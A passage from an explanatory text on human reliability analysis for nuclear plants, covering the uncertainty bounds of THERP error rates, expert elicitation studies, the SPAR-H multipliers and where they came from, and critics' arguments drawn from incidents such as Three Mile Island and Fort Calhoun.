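For nuclear plant staff, Swain and Guttmann assumed a ratio of four to one between the 95th and 5th percentiles. In a lognormal distribution, this gives a standard deviation of ln(4)/(2 × 1.645) = 0.42 for the logarithm of the HEP. They then widened the bounds to allow for differences between plants and tasks, and for the chance that the nominal HEP itself was wrong. Their general guidelines were:

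| Nominal HEP | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Divide by 10 | Multiply by 10 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Divide by 3 | Multiply by 3 |
| Above 0.01 | Divide by 5 | Multiply by 2 to 5 |

With an error factor of 3, the upper bound is nine times the lower one, which is more than double the assumed ratio between workers. Rook's records support only part of this range, and the authors added the rest to allow for what they did not know.

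The choice of a lognormal distribution matters less. During WASH-1400, William Vesely of the NRC tried several distributions for the human error rates and found that the choice did not materially change the estimates of how often safety systems would be unavailable. His test did not check whether the middle values were correct.

### What the authors thought the numbers were good for

Swain and Guttmann say that some of their HEPs could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. In the earlier pipe-break example, we estimated core damage about once in 91,000 years using an HEP of 0.01. Damage would occur about once in 9,900 years if the true HEP were 0.1, and about once in 500,000 years if it were 0.001.

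They thought the rates were adequate for comparing equipment, procedures or working practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. They asked users to treat many of the values as hypotheses and to report any tests of them. When they were unsure, they tried to choose a pessimistic value. An analyst who knew a particular plant could narrow the bounds.

The draft also does not cover refuelling or the use of computer displays. It gives no human error probability (HEP) for errors of judgment because there were too few cases to estimate one.

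Swain and Guttmann expected some analysts to misuse the handbook. Beginners tend to overlook how workers influence one another and to assume that people do as they are told, and both mistakes make the human error probabilities (HEPs) too low. Jens Rasmussen compared the handbook to a surgical manual for a ship's captain, who could do a good deal with it but would still sometimes need a surgeon.

### Asking experts more systematically

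Swain had long wanted better data. At a US Navy workshop (Jenkins, ed., 1971), he spoke about developing a new bank of human error rates, but the Navy never carried out the plan. The NRC later decided it needed such a bank for nuclear risk assessments, and Sandia commissioned *Human-reliability data bank for nuclear power plant operations*, a review of the existing banks. Because new data would take years to collect, the NRC also paid for research on expert elicitation, which obtains probabilities from specialists' structured judgments.

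Earlier results with expert estimates had been discouraging. Swain and Guttmann cite a 1977 study in which 12 specialists estimated the probabilities of ten hazardous events. For one event, the highest estimate was 50,000 times the lowest. But Rook had argued in 1964 that people could reliably rank tasks by their likelihood of error, even if they could not give accurate probabilities.

*Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz, 1982) reviewed how well different professions estimate probabilities. Weather forecasters did best. In two studies, their stated chances of rain or snow differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.028 to 0.044. Doctors and nurses also did fairly well, though they tended somewhat to overestimate the chance of severe outcomes. Bankers and stock analysts often did no better than someone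 who gave every outcome the same probability, but they were predicting prices that move almost at random.

The forecasters' success may not carry over to human error. They made probability forecasts routinely, could check them against the weather, and had employers who considered accuracy in promotions. A specialist estimating the chance of a rare control-room mistake seldom finds out whether the estimate was right. In *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities*, Seaver and Stillwell (1983) also warned that experts may judge very small probabilities poorly and be less accurate outside their specialty. They described five elicitation procedures that could reduce these problems.

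In *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984) tested two of the five methods on 35 tasks at boiling water reactors. In direct estimation, each expert gives an HEP for a task, with upper and lower bounds. In paired comparison, each expert sees two tasks at a time and chooses the one more likely to go wrong. The analyst uses the share of experts who chose each task to place all the tasks on a scale. To convert positions on this scale into probabilities, the analyst also needs anchors, which are a few tasks whose HEPs come from another source.

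Comer and colleagues found that the experts' judgments were consistent and that the different methods gave broadly similar HEPs. They preferred direct estimation, which was easier to use and gave better results. But they had no actual error frequencies for the tasks, so they could not check whether the estimates were accurate. Experts with similar training may agree because they share mistaken beliefs.

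Other estimates provided only a limited check on the experts' results. Comer and colleagues had simulator estimates for just four of the tasks. They also compared the results with the THERP handbook, but the anchors in some of the paired comparisons came from that handbook, which made agreement more likely.

The NRC eventually built a data bank. Reece, Gertman and colleagues (1990) report in *Nuclear Computerized Library for Assessing Reactor Reliability (NUCLARR)* that it held 1,212 records of human error probabilities (HEPs). Some sources gave the number of errors and opportunities. Others gave only an estimated HEP with bounds, and the NUCLARR team calculated how many errors and opportunities would have produced those values. A NUCLARR record could therefore look like a count of observed errors when it was actually an estimate.

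## How does SPAR-H simplify the calculation, and what are its multipliers based on?

A THERP analyst has to find a table entry for every step of a job, which takes a lot of training and time. In 1987 Swain published a shorter version called ASEP, which analysts used mainly for rough first estimates. The NRC wanted an even simpler method for its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which reviews events at working plants to judge how close they came to a serious accident. Harold Blackman and J. C. Byers of the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory produced it in 1995. After revisions in 1999 and 2005 it became SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method, named after the NRC's risk models of American plants.

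A SPAR-H analyst decides whether the work involves diagnosis, action or both, and then rates eight circumstances on a worksheet, instead of searching the tables for a similar task. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) point out in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, written for NRC risk analysts, that the method only quantifies HFEs. Someone else must already have identified them and placed them in the PRA.

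### Two nominal values and eight factors

Diagnosis covers all the thinking in a task, from working out what has gone wrong to simply deciding to act, and has a nominal HEP of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button, and has a nominal HEP of 0.001. The analyst multiplies each nominal HEP by one number for each of the eight PSFs. These are the 2005 values for a plant running at power:

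| PSF | Level | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate | HEP = 1 | HEP = 1 |
| | Barely adequate | 10 | 10 |
| | Extra | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Expansive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 | 5 |
| | High | 2 | 2 |
| Complexity | High | 5 | 5 |
| | Moderate | 2 | 2 |
| | Obvious diagnosis | 0.1 | – |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 | 3 |
| | High | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available | 50 | 50 |
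| | Incomplete | 20 | 20 |
| | Available but poor | 5 | 5 |
| | Guide the diagnosis | 0.5 | – |
| Ergonomics | Missing or misleading | 50 | 50 |
| | Poor | 10 | 10 |
| | Good | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit | HEP = 1 | HEP = 1 |
| | Degraded | 5 | 5 |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 | 5 |
| | Good | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Every factor also has a nominal level with a multiplier of 1, which the analyst uses unless the factor clearly drives performance in the situation. The analyst uses 1 for missing information too, so an analyst who knows nothing about a plant's training gets the same HEP as one who has found it adequate.

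The time ratings depend on how much time the crew has compared with how much it needs. For a diagnosis, for example, "extra time" means up to twice the nominal time and more than 30 minutes. That rating divides the HEP by ten, so a small change in an uncertain time estimate can greatly change the result. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts against reading the 30-minute limit too literally.

Most HFEs involve both diagnosis and action, and Whaley and colleagues want a written justification whenever an analyst leaves one out. Leaving out diagnosis changes the estimate for the recirculation valve in the earlier pump test. THERP gives 0.003 for forgetting to close the valve. Under nominal conditions, a SPAR-H analyst gets 0.001 by treating the task as pure action, or about 0.011 by following the default and including diagnosis.

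### A worked example

Suppose a crew must work out which of several systems has failed while alarms are sounding and the readings conflict. The analyst rates the time as barely adequate (10), the stress as high (2) and the complexity as high (5). The product of the multipliers, C, is 100, and plain multiplication gives an HEP of 0.01 × 100 = 1. This means the crew is certain to fail, although none of the three ratings implies that on its own. Other combinations can give an impossible probability, such as 0.01 × 50 × 50 = 25 for a crew with no procedure and misleading instruments.

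SPAR-H therefore has a correction, in which N is the nominal HEP:

HEP = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

For the crew above, this is 1 / (0.99 + 1), or about 0.50. The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 99, which is a probability of 100/199. The probability stays below 1 however large C becomes. The correction makes little difference at small values. For example, if C is 8, it changes the HEP from 0.08 to 0.075.

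The guidance is inconsistent about when to use the correction. The 2005 worksheets call for it when three or more factors are negative, so it applies here. Whaley and colleagues reserve it for cases where plain multiplication gives a result above 1. The crew's result is exactly 1, so it stays at 1 if their rule is read literally. This rule can give a worse situation a lower probability of error. If the plant's work processes are also poor, C rises to 200, the correction applies, and the HEP drops to 0.67.

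The three-factor rule has a similar flaw. Barely adequate time and high complexity, without high stress, give an uncorrected HEP of 0.01 × 50 = 0.50. Adding high stress triggers the correction, so the HEP rises only to 0.503. An analyst who applied the correction formula every time would get 0.34 for two factors, 0.50 for three and 0.67 for four.

Analysts may also count the same problem more than once when they rate the factors, because a complicated task takes longer and a shortage of time is stressful. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to give several factors a negative rating only if each one affects the crew in its own right. If the stress and apparent complexity in this example both come from having too little time, the analyst should keep only the multiplier for time, which makes the HEP 0.1, a fifth of the earlier result.

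The estimate must also include the action. Analysts usually reserve enough time for the action first and leave the rest for diagnosis, so the action here has nominal time. Under high stress, its HEP is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The probability that the crew fails at diagnosis, action or both is 0.5025 + 0.002 − (0.5025 × 0.002), which is still about 0.50. Even under nominal conditions, diagnosis accounts for ten-elevenths of the combined HEP.

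### Dependence and the lower limit

SPAR-H keeps THERP's five levels of dependence and their formulas. The analyst considers whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew receives new cues in between. A table on the worksheet converts the answers into a level.

THERP applies dependence to small actions within a job, such as setting two adjacent switches, where some dependence is normal. SPAR-H applies it to whole HFEs. Whaley and colleagues argue that two HFEs are usually independent unless the same mistaken belief about the plant underlies both. They tell analysts to justify dependence before assigning a level, but let analysts depart from the worksheet's table if they document their reasons.

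The choice of dependence level can affect the result more than the multipliers do. Suppose the crew in the example faces a second HFE later in the accident, with a nominal HEP of 0.011. If the two are independent, the probability of both is about 0.0055. With high dependence, the second HEP becomes (1 + 0.011)/2 = 0.51, and the probability of both is about 0.25, 46 times as high.

When several people check the same work, another rule sets the minimum level of dependence at moderate for the third error in a series and high for the fourth. Some analysts had been applying this rule to any third or fourth HFE in an accident sequence, but Whaley and colleagues restrict it to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder. They could not think of a case in the NRC's plant models where one HFE served as a check on another.

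The suggested lower limit for a single human error probability (HEP) is 1 in 100,000. Without it, the most favourable rating on every factor would give a diagnosis an HEP of one in a million. Whaley and colleagues explain the limit with the example of heart attacks, which kill about one in a million men in their forties per hour. At such low probabilities, the operator's sudden death is as likely as the modelled error, and so are many other remote causes that nobody has included. They also note that a crew with plenty of time can still make a mistake it cannot undo, as at Three Mile Island, where the operators had hours.

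### Where the nominal values came from

The 2005 manual does not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman (2007) reconstructed their origin in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Blackman had helped develop the method, so the paper is partly a developer's own account.

The nominal HEP for diagnosis is THERP's median estimate for a control room crew with 30 minutes to recognise an abnormal event. The developers chose 30 minutes because of a general rule that operators should have about that long before they need to act. The nominal HEP for action comes from WASH-1400, which gives a 0.001 chance of operating a switch wrongly if the operator has made the right decision. Several THERP entries have the same value, including the one for selecting the wrong valve when the right one is clearly labelled and set apart from others.

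Boring and Blackman describe both nominal HEPs as average error rates, but the THERP value for diagnosis is a median. If its error factor were 10, the corresponding mean would be about 0.027.

### Multipliers matched to THERP

To set most of the multipliers, the developers compared the HEPs of THERP tasks that seemed to represent good and bad conditions. Where they found no suitable tasks, they used other methods or their own judgment. HEART and CREAM, which appear in the table below, are European methods from 1988 and 1998 that also adjust a basic error rate for circumstances.

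| PSF | Basis of the 2005 multipliers |
|---|---|
| Available time | THERP's HEPs for diagnosis within 1, 20, 30 and 60 minutes, and within a day |
| Stress | THERP's multipliers for skilled staff |
| Complexity | THERP's HEPs for responding to one, three, four and six alarms at once |
| Experience and training | THERP's comparison of novices and skilled staff, adjusted by judgment |
| Procedures | THERP's HEPs for omitting a step; judgment for the credit |
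| Ergonomics | THERP's HEPs for badly labelled valves and badly designed controls; no THERP value for the credit |
| Fitness for duty | Judgment, with reference to HEART |
| Work processes | HEART for poor processes and CREAM for good ones, with some judgment |

A match with THERP does not mean that anyone measured the effect: THERP's stress multipliers, for example, were themselves judgments.

Of SPAR-H's multipliers, those for available time match THERP's numbers most closely. THERP's HEP for diagnosis falls from 0.1 at 20 minutes to 0.01 at 30 minutes and 0.001 at an hour, and dividing each by the 30-minute value gives the multipliers of 10, 1 and 0.1. But THERP measures time from the start of the event, while SPAR-H compares the time available with the time needed. A crew that has an hour for a diagnosis that takes an hour has an HEP of 0.001 in THERP but 0.1 in SPAR-H, where its time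 is rated barely adequate.

Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, note that SPAR-H also omits THERP's HEP of 0.5 for diagnosis within ten minutes, and that Boring and Blackman do not explain why. They argue that this value, which implies a multiplier of 50, may better fit barely adequate time. Using 50 instead of 10 raises the HEP in the worked example from 0.50 to 0.83.

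Under extreme stress, SPAR-H multiplies the nominal HEP for diagnosis by 5, which gives 0.05, whereas THERP assigns 0.25. Boring and Blackman defend the lower figure by citing the scarcity of data and the large variation between people in such conditions. Those are good reasons to doubt 0.25, which Swain and Guttmann pieced together from studies of bomber crews and frightened soldiers, but they are no more reason to choose a lower number than a higher one.

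Complexity has no direct equivalent in THERP, so the developers used the number of simultaneous alarms as a substitute. THERP's HEP is 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six, which gives multipliers of 1, 2 and 5. An analyst may apply these multipliers to a task that is complex for some other reason, such as an unfamiliar arrangement of valves. The multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading instruments is also based on an indirect substitute, THERP's HEP of 0.05 for a control that works in the opposite way to what people expect.

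### Multipliers set by judgment or analogy

Some of the 1995 values had no source in THERP. The developers knew that fatigue, illness and intoxication had contributed to serious accidents, but found little evidence on how much they raise error rates. They chose a deliberately pessimistic screening multiplier of 25 for anyone unfit for duty. In later versions, an unfit person is treated as certain to fail, and a new level for degraded fitness has a multiplier of 5, slightly higher than HEART suggests.

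The developers thought a crew with poor dynamics, meaning bad communication and teamwork, performs about as poorly as one without training or procedures. Both of those conditions had a multiplier of 10, so they also assigned 10 to poor crew dynamics.

The multiplier of 10 for missing procedures only loosely matched the THERP entry listed beside it. That entry covers people checking someone else's work, who do about twice as badly without written instructions. Boring and Blackman give no calculation for getting from this factor of 2 to 10.

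By 2005 the analogy no longer held. The multiplier for missing procedures had risen to 50, while crew dynamics had become part of work processes, with a multiplier of 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action. The diagnosis multipliers for two conditions that the developers had once considered equally harmful now differed by a factor of 25.

The new multiplier of 50 corresponds to THERP's HEP of 0.05 for omitting a step when staff have a written procedure but do not use it. In 1995 the developers had matched the same entry to poor procedures in diagnosis, with a multiplier of 5. The multipliers differ because the nominal HEP is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. A multiplier taken from THERP therefore depends on whether the developers treated the entry as diagnosis or action, and THERP does not clearly separate the two.

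Laumann and Rasmussen identify another inconsistency. If a plant has no procedure for a task, the multiplier is 50. If the plant has a procedure but the crew ignores it, the analyst records poor work processes, and the multiplier is at most 5. The crew works without a procedure in both cases, and the THERP entry on which the 50 is based describes the second case.

The 1995 version already gave some credit for good conditions, with multipliers of 0.5 for experienced, well-trained staff, 0.7 for good ergonomics in refitted plants and 0.4 for good ergonomics in new plants. The 1999 revision added more credits, including those for extra time and for procedures that guide diagnosis. THERP offered no general way to reward good conditions, so the developers relied on expert judgment. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the added values have no direct link to THERP or to empirical data, and say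 the developers kept them small to avoid giving too much credit. The multiplier for procedures that guide diagnosis, for example, is 0.5. The credits for time are much larger and do correspond to THERP values, but Laumann and Rasmussen consider the hundredfold reduction for expansive time very optimistic and leave it out of their proposed revision.

Laumann and Rasmussen's revision of SPAR-H, intended for the petroleum industry, would also increase the penalty for inexperience. SPAR-H defines low experience as less than about six months in the job. Laumann and Rasmussen cite research that found performance was more strongly linked to how often people had done a particular task than to how long they had been in the job. They propose a multiplier of 50 for a crew with no training on the task, compared with SPAR-H's maximum of 10. They present their values as a basis for discussion and recommend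 that experts review the research before anyone settles on new multipliers.

### Do the factors multiply, and are they independent?

Boring and Blackman warn that the effects of the factors may not multiply as the method assumes, and that the factors may not be independent. They leave both questions to future research, and say that SPAR-H does not guarantee valid HEPs.

Some evidence now suggests that not all the factors are independent. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) uses correlations that Park and colleagues had calculated from reports of trouble at Korean nuclear plants. The correlation was 0.65 between available time and stress, 0.59 between stress and complexity, and 0.52 between time and complexity, so the three factors in the worked example tended to occur together. Other pairs were almost unrelated,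 such as ergonomics and fitness for duty, at −0.05.

Takao and colleagues then estimated how much this could matter for stress and complexity. Suppose that errors are five times as frequent in highly complex situations. If those situations also tend to be stressful, some of the increase is due to stress, and the multiplier for complexity alone should be lower than 5. They assumed that the multipliers follow a normal distribution and that both factors vary equally. If x is the corrected multiplier, M the original one and r the correlation, their equation reduces to:

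x × (1 + r × (x − 1)) = M

With r = 0.588, a multiplier of 5 falls to 2.59 and a multiplier of 2 falls to 1.53. The multiplier for an obvious diagnosis rises from 0.1 to 0.19, so it reduces the HEP less. If the analyst used the lower values for stress and complexity in the worked example, C would fall from 100 to about 40, and the HEP from 0.50 to 0.29.

Takao and colleagues' calculation assumes that SPAR-H's multipliers came from a large body of data in which stress and complexity occurred together. But according to Boring and Blackman, the developers took the stress and complexity multipliers from separate THERP tables. The results are therefore better evidence of how sensitive a human error probability is to overlap between stress and complexity than of what the multipliers should be.

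Some of the overlap may also come from the definitions. Laumann and Rasmussen cite Boring's earlier finding that analysts' ratings of time and stress correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. SPAR-H counts feeling rushed as stress, although it usually results from a lack of time. Two analysts may therefore record the same problem under different factors, or one analyst may record it under both. Laumann and Rasmussen would move time pressure into the available time factor and limit the stress factor to fear of harm.

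These correlations measure how often factors occur together, which does not determine whether their combined effect is the product of their separate effects. To test that, researchers would need the error rate for the same task under normal conditions, under each factor alone and under both together. Incident reports from plants cannot supply those rates because they leave out most successes.

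## What do critics say the methods cannot capture?

In 1988 a panel of the United States National Research Council reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research on people in nuclear plants. The National Academies' *Human Performance* described most of the work on error rates as an attempt to improve "sophisticated guesses". The panel agreed that risk assessments should try to predict human error, but did not think existing methods did so adequately. Other critics have objected less to the numbers than to how the methods describe people at work. Better data would do much more to address the panel's complaint than this one.

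### Estimates without measurements

The panel argued that an expert's estimate is usable only if someone has compared it with the actual frequency of errors. But once researchers have measured that frequency, they no longer need the estimate. The panel therefore accepted expert judgment only as a stopgap for tasks nobody had yet measured, and wanted the NRC to fund measurement instead.

This argument overlooks one legitimate use of experts, which is to test them on tasks with known error rates and then rely on the most accurate ones for other tasks. Comer and colleagues could not do this because they had no measured rates for their 35 tasks.

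Even simple counts of human error depended on which records people used. The National Academies panel cited one estimate, from Licensee Event Reports, that 20 per cent of failures involved human error, and another, from reports of lost safety functions, that put the share at 65 per cent.

In 2008 Swain told Boring that he had always said his THERP tables were "not written in stone", and that he was disappointed by the lack of research to improve them.

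The panel considered error rates a proper goal for research and thought a comprehensive bank of measured rates was desirable. But a plant manager cannot learn from a rate when an error is likely or how to prevent it, so the panel thought it more valuable to study the causes and timing of errors. If maintenance workers keep leaving valves in the wrong position, finding out why is, in the panel's view, far more important than estimating how often it happens.

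### Dividing work into steps

Ed Dougherty, an American risk analyst, called for a second generation of methods in 1990. *Context and human reliability analysis* (Dougherty, 1993) describes his objections to the first in more detail. THERP analysts assume they can work out the reliability of a job from the reliability of its separate actions. Erik Hollnagel, who later developed CREAM, called this way of modelling people the "procedural prototype".

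Analysts have no objective rule for when to stop dividing a task into steps. Suppose one analyst treats closing a valve as a single step with an HEP of 0.003. A second analyst splits the job into finding the valve, turning the handle and checking the indicator, and gives each step an HEP of 0.003. The total triples to about 0.009, although the operator does the same work. The THERP tables limit this freedom by tying each rate to a particular kind of action, but they do not remove it.

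Dougherty also argued that people's errors depend on the situation and on what they believe about it. An accident he describes, at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1981, illustrates this. An operator had orders to open two valves in one place and to check that two others, elsewhere, were closed. The operator reached the second pair first and telephoned the control room, where a colleague said to open the two valves. Neither said which valves they meant. The operator opened the pair that should have stayed closed, and then the other pair. About 180,000 litres of reactor coolant sprayed into the reactor building, along with 300,000 litres from a storage tank.

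An analyst working from a list of these steps might have included forgetting a valve and mistaking one valve for another as possible errors, but the operator made neither. The accident happened because the operator reached the valves in an unexpected order and two people misunderstood each other on the telephone.

Dougherty has a similar objection to models that calculate the chance of failure from the time available, as THERP's diagnosis model does. In the earlier pipe-break example, operators must open valves when a storage tank runs low. Real operators know this will happen and have practised for it on a simulator, so they start thinking about it before the alarm sounds. An analyst who starts the clock at the alarm ignores this preparation, but starting it at the pipe break is also wrong. These models also give implausibly low probabilities when the crew has plenty of time. In response,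 one analyst refused to go below 1 in 100,000.

*Human centered modeling in human reliability analysis* makes the related criticism that the methods treat operators mainly as people who respond to signals, and neglect their goals, attitudes and culture. PSFs partly answer this criticism, because they let an analyst allow for circumstances. But a multiplier only changes the probability of an error the analyst has already listed. In SPAR-H, high stress doubles the HEP for diagnosis, but the analyst still does not know which wrong conclusion the crew would reach or what they would do next.

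Critics also doubt that people and procedures back each other up as well as analysts assume. Le Bot (2003), in *Human reliability data, human error and accident models*, draws on experience at the French electricity company EDF to explain the problem. For a serious accident to happen, an operator must make a mistake and not notice it, colleagues must miss it, and the procedures must fail to correct it. If three such defences each fail one time in 100 and are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. Le Bot thinks this kind of calculation is wrong because the defences obviously depend on one another.

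In a simulator example from Dougherty, a supervisor read out each instruction, and an operator was supposed to repeat it and then carry it out. Often the operator had already taken the next step and merely repeated the words, so the supervisor was not providing a second check. THERP can represent this as high dependence between the three defences, which makes the probability that all of them fail 0.01 × 0.505 × 0.505, or about 0.0026, instead of the one in a million it would be if they were independent. But the analyst has to know how the crew really works to choose that level of dependence.

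The two sides are closer than the criticism suggests. Boring points out that Swain and Guttmann did discuss thinking, context and errors of commission, and that later developers built on those discussions. Dougherty thinks Swain was right to start with a task analysis, because nuclear crews work from written procedures and analysts have to judge errors against them. He would also use THERP for some unintentional errors, such as technicians working on the wrong reactor unit. His main concern is errors that follow from a decision.

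### Three Mile Island and errors of commission

The accident at Three Mile Island began when the plant lost its feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps could not supply any because of an earlier human error. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened after three seconds but failed to close, so coolant escaped. About four minutes into the accident, the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. They blocked the leak only after 2 hours and 22 minutes.

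The operators believed the reactor had too much water because the level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They feared it would fill completely. A gauge that could have revealed the leak was on a back panel. Dougherty counts seven significant signals in the 28 seconds after the relief valve opened. He identifies four major errors by the crew, and only one of them, cutting back the pumps, was an error of commission.

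Earlier training had made this action more likely. According to Le Bot, designers in the early 1970s relied on automatic systems to control an accident and expected operators mostly to switch those systems off when they were no longer useful. The systems often started when the plant did not need them, so switching them off was usually right.

In the pipe-break example, the crew could fail only by leaving the valves closed. Suppose there is also a 0.01 chance that the crew wrongly stops a working pump and does not restart it. The estimated frequency of core damage then rises from once in 91,000 years to about once in 48,000. An analyst who had not thought of this error would have given it no probability, and would have missed the difference even with more accurate HEPs for the errors already in the tree.

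Analysts can add this error now that they know about it, but it is harder to list wrong actions that no crew has yet taken. They also have to decide what would lead a crew to take them. Dougherty's *Human errors of commission revisited* (1997) describes a case at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska in July 1992. A safety valve failed to close fully and coolant leaked out. The crew then shut down two of the three emergency injection pumps, as their procedure allowed if the coolant was far enough below boiling point. It appeared to be, because the pressure gauge on the front panel read too high.

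Two accurate gauges were on a back panel. A technical adviser found that they didn't match the front gauge and reported it, but the senior operator trusted the colleague reading the front gauge. The operator and that colleague normally worked together, while the adviser had come from another team because of a holiday. The mistake did little harm, and one reviewer even praised the crew's teamwork.

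The crew's error could be called an omission, because they did not increase the flow of water, or a commission, because they reduced it. Dougherty considers the distinction irrelevant to the cause, since the same false belief explains the error either way. If he is right, adding a list of wrong actions to THERP would only partly solve the problem. The analyst would also need to ask what a crew might wrongly believe, and which actions would then seem sensible.

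Departing from a procedure is not always a mistake. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, the reactor lost all its feedwater. An operator trying to start the backup supply pressed the wrong two buttons on a ten-button panel and cut off the steam generators instead. Later, the procedure called for cooling the reactor by pumping in water and releasing it through a relief valve. The crew held off because they expected another plan to work, and it did. The plant's owner later changed the procedure to match what they had done, although the NRC kept the plant shut for 14 months over the violation.

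An analyst who defined the HFE as failing to follow that procedure would have counted the crew's choice as a failure. Defining it as failing to keep the core cool would avoid this but make it harder to say in advance which actions count as errors. Le Bot prefers the second definition and judges operators by whether the plant gets the cooling it needs.

These criticisms persuaded at least some of the methods' users. *New methods for human reliability analysis* describes real events as "decidedly different" from the results of the analyses. The NRC had already started a project at Brookhaven National Laboratory in February 1992 to develop a more realistic method, because events at real plants had made the limits of the existing ones apparent.

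### Errors made before the accident

The error that disabled the backup feedwater at Three Mile Island was a latent error, one that does no visible harm until something else goes wrong. Researchers at the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory looked for such errors in 48 significant events at American plants, nearly all from 1992 to 1997. The results appear in the NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002).

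The researchers found 270 human errors across 37 of the events. Of the errors, 220 (81 per cent) were latent, and only 50 happened as the event began or while the crew was responding. Errors in design or design changes played a part in 81 per cent of the 37 events, and maintenance errors in 76 per cent. In 41 per cent, the plant's staff had failed to act on a known problem or an earlier warning.

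The most serious event was at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in January 1996, when ice crystals threatened the plant's supply of cooling water. The pipe meant to keep the intake warm was poorly designed. Operators used specifications based on assumptions about icing that engineers had not properly tested, and the plant had not responded to industry warnings. The crew did not recognise the icing. In all, seven human errors contributed to the plant upset and to 12 of the failures in the risk model. The researchers estimated that the chance of core damage, given everything that had gone wrong, was about 1 in 190.

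The researchers attributed an average of 62 per cent of the increase in risk to human error. They could calculate the human share for 23 of the 37 events, and those shares average 92 per cent. The average is 62 per cent only if the 11 events without human error count as zeros. The researchers also used a broad rule for assigning blame. If poor maintenance, poor training or a missed warning had influenced a component's failure, they attributed the whole failure to people. They had also chosen events in which human performance was likely to matter.

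The main reply to this criticism comes from the NRC researchers themselves, who note that PRA analysts usually take a pump's failure rate from records that include failures due to bad maintenance and design. Their estimate of total risk can therefore be roughly right even if nobody has listed the human errors behind those failures. The review also covered only events that stopped well short of core damage, so it offers little evidence about how crews perform in severe accidents. And it did not measure how much the operators helped, although they brought every event to a safe end.

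But counting human errors as equipment failures causes two problems. First, an analyst who sets all the listed human errors to 0 to see how much people matter will underestimate their effect. The researchers said nobody knew what share of equipment failures was due to people.

The other problem is that one error can disable several pieces of equipment. At the South Texas plant, errors in a single task put both emergency diesel generators out of service. Suppose each of two generators is unavailable 2 per cent of the time. If the causes are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.04 per cent of the time. If a shared maintenance error accounts for half of each generator's unavailability, the figure is about 1 per cent, 25 times as high. The 2 per cent figure for each generator is correct in both cases. Analysts can add a separate event for failures with a shared cause, but only if they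 know the cause exists.

Organisations are even harder to represent than individual maintenance errors. French (2009) concluded in *Human Reliability Analysis* that no method had yet combined what researchers know about individuals, teams and organisations into one assessment of risk.

### Deliberate harm

Swain and Guttmann say that their handbook "does not deal with malevolent behavior". They expect some readers to see this as a limitation, and reply that deliberate harm is not an error.

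The methods exclude sabotage but cover some deliberate rule-breaking. THERP has rates for workers who ignore a procedure or misuse a checklist, usually to save effort. Dougherty, following the psychologist James Reason, distinguishes sabotage from other rule-breaking by the person's goal. The Davis-Besse crew broke a rule to protect the reactor, whereas a saboteur has a different goal from everyone else.

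This boundary is sensible for a study of error, but it limits what the final number means. THERP's rates describe failures by people who are trying to succeed, and its dependence formulas describe how one such failure makes another more likely. A saboteur can choose a day when the backup pump is under repair, or open two valves as easily as one. The probability of losing both valves is then roughly the probability that someone decides to attack and is able to, which can't be estimated from records of honest mistakes. A plant owner who treats the PRA total as the whole risk from people is therefore assuming that the probability of sabotage is 0.

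### The case for using the estimates anyway

Swain and Guttmann thought the alternatives were worse. Many analysts in 1980 still left human error out of their calculations or made unrealistic assumptions about it, and Swain and Guttmann warned that either practice could lead to dangerous conclusions.

The analysis can also be useful when the final number is poor. Boring says that HRA and PRA help a plant's owner find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. Swain and Guttmann wanted their readers to recognise badly designed equipment and procedures that would lead to errors. At Davis-Besse, for example, the owner had told the NRC before the accident that it planned to improve the panel with ten buttons, but had not yet done so. A ranking of weaknesses might have helped get the panel fixed in time.

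Errors in the rates affect a ranking less than a total. If every HEP is too low by the same factor, the order of the human errors stays the same. Le Bot accepts that general data such as THERP's are useful for ranking and comparison, even if they do not represent how people really behave. EDF used a simplified method for errors made before an accident. Its analysts started with the same probability, 0.03, that each component was in the wrong position, then adjusted for the chance that someone would notice.

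General data also fail to reflect some improvements. According to Le Bot, American plants that used THERP or similar methods had difficulty showing the effect of better training, organisation or procedures. An owner who relied on such a ranking might therefore spend money on a new display, which has an entry in the tables, when better teamwork would have prevented more accidents. The ranking also leaves out any error the analyst did not think of.

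Some critics wanted to give up numbers and concentrate on describing how errors happen. Dougherty shared some of their concerns but thought it was too early for that. A PRA still needs a value for the operator's branch, so an analyst without an estimate has to assume one.

### Which problems could better data solve?

More measurements would help most with routine actions, such as reading a gauge or restoring a valve. Even for these, researchers would need about 1,000 trials without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 0.003, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. Julius Persensky, who led human factors research at the NRC, told Boring and colleagues that studies would need many more participants, or would need to run for longer, to observe such rare errors. He also complained that HRA specialists had not clearly explained which data they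 needed.

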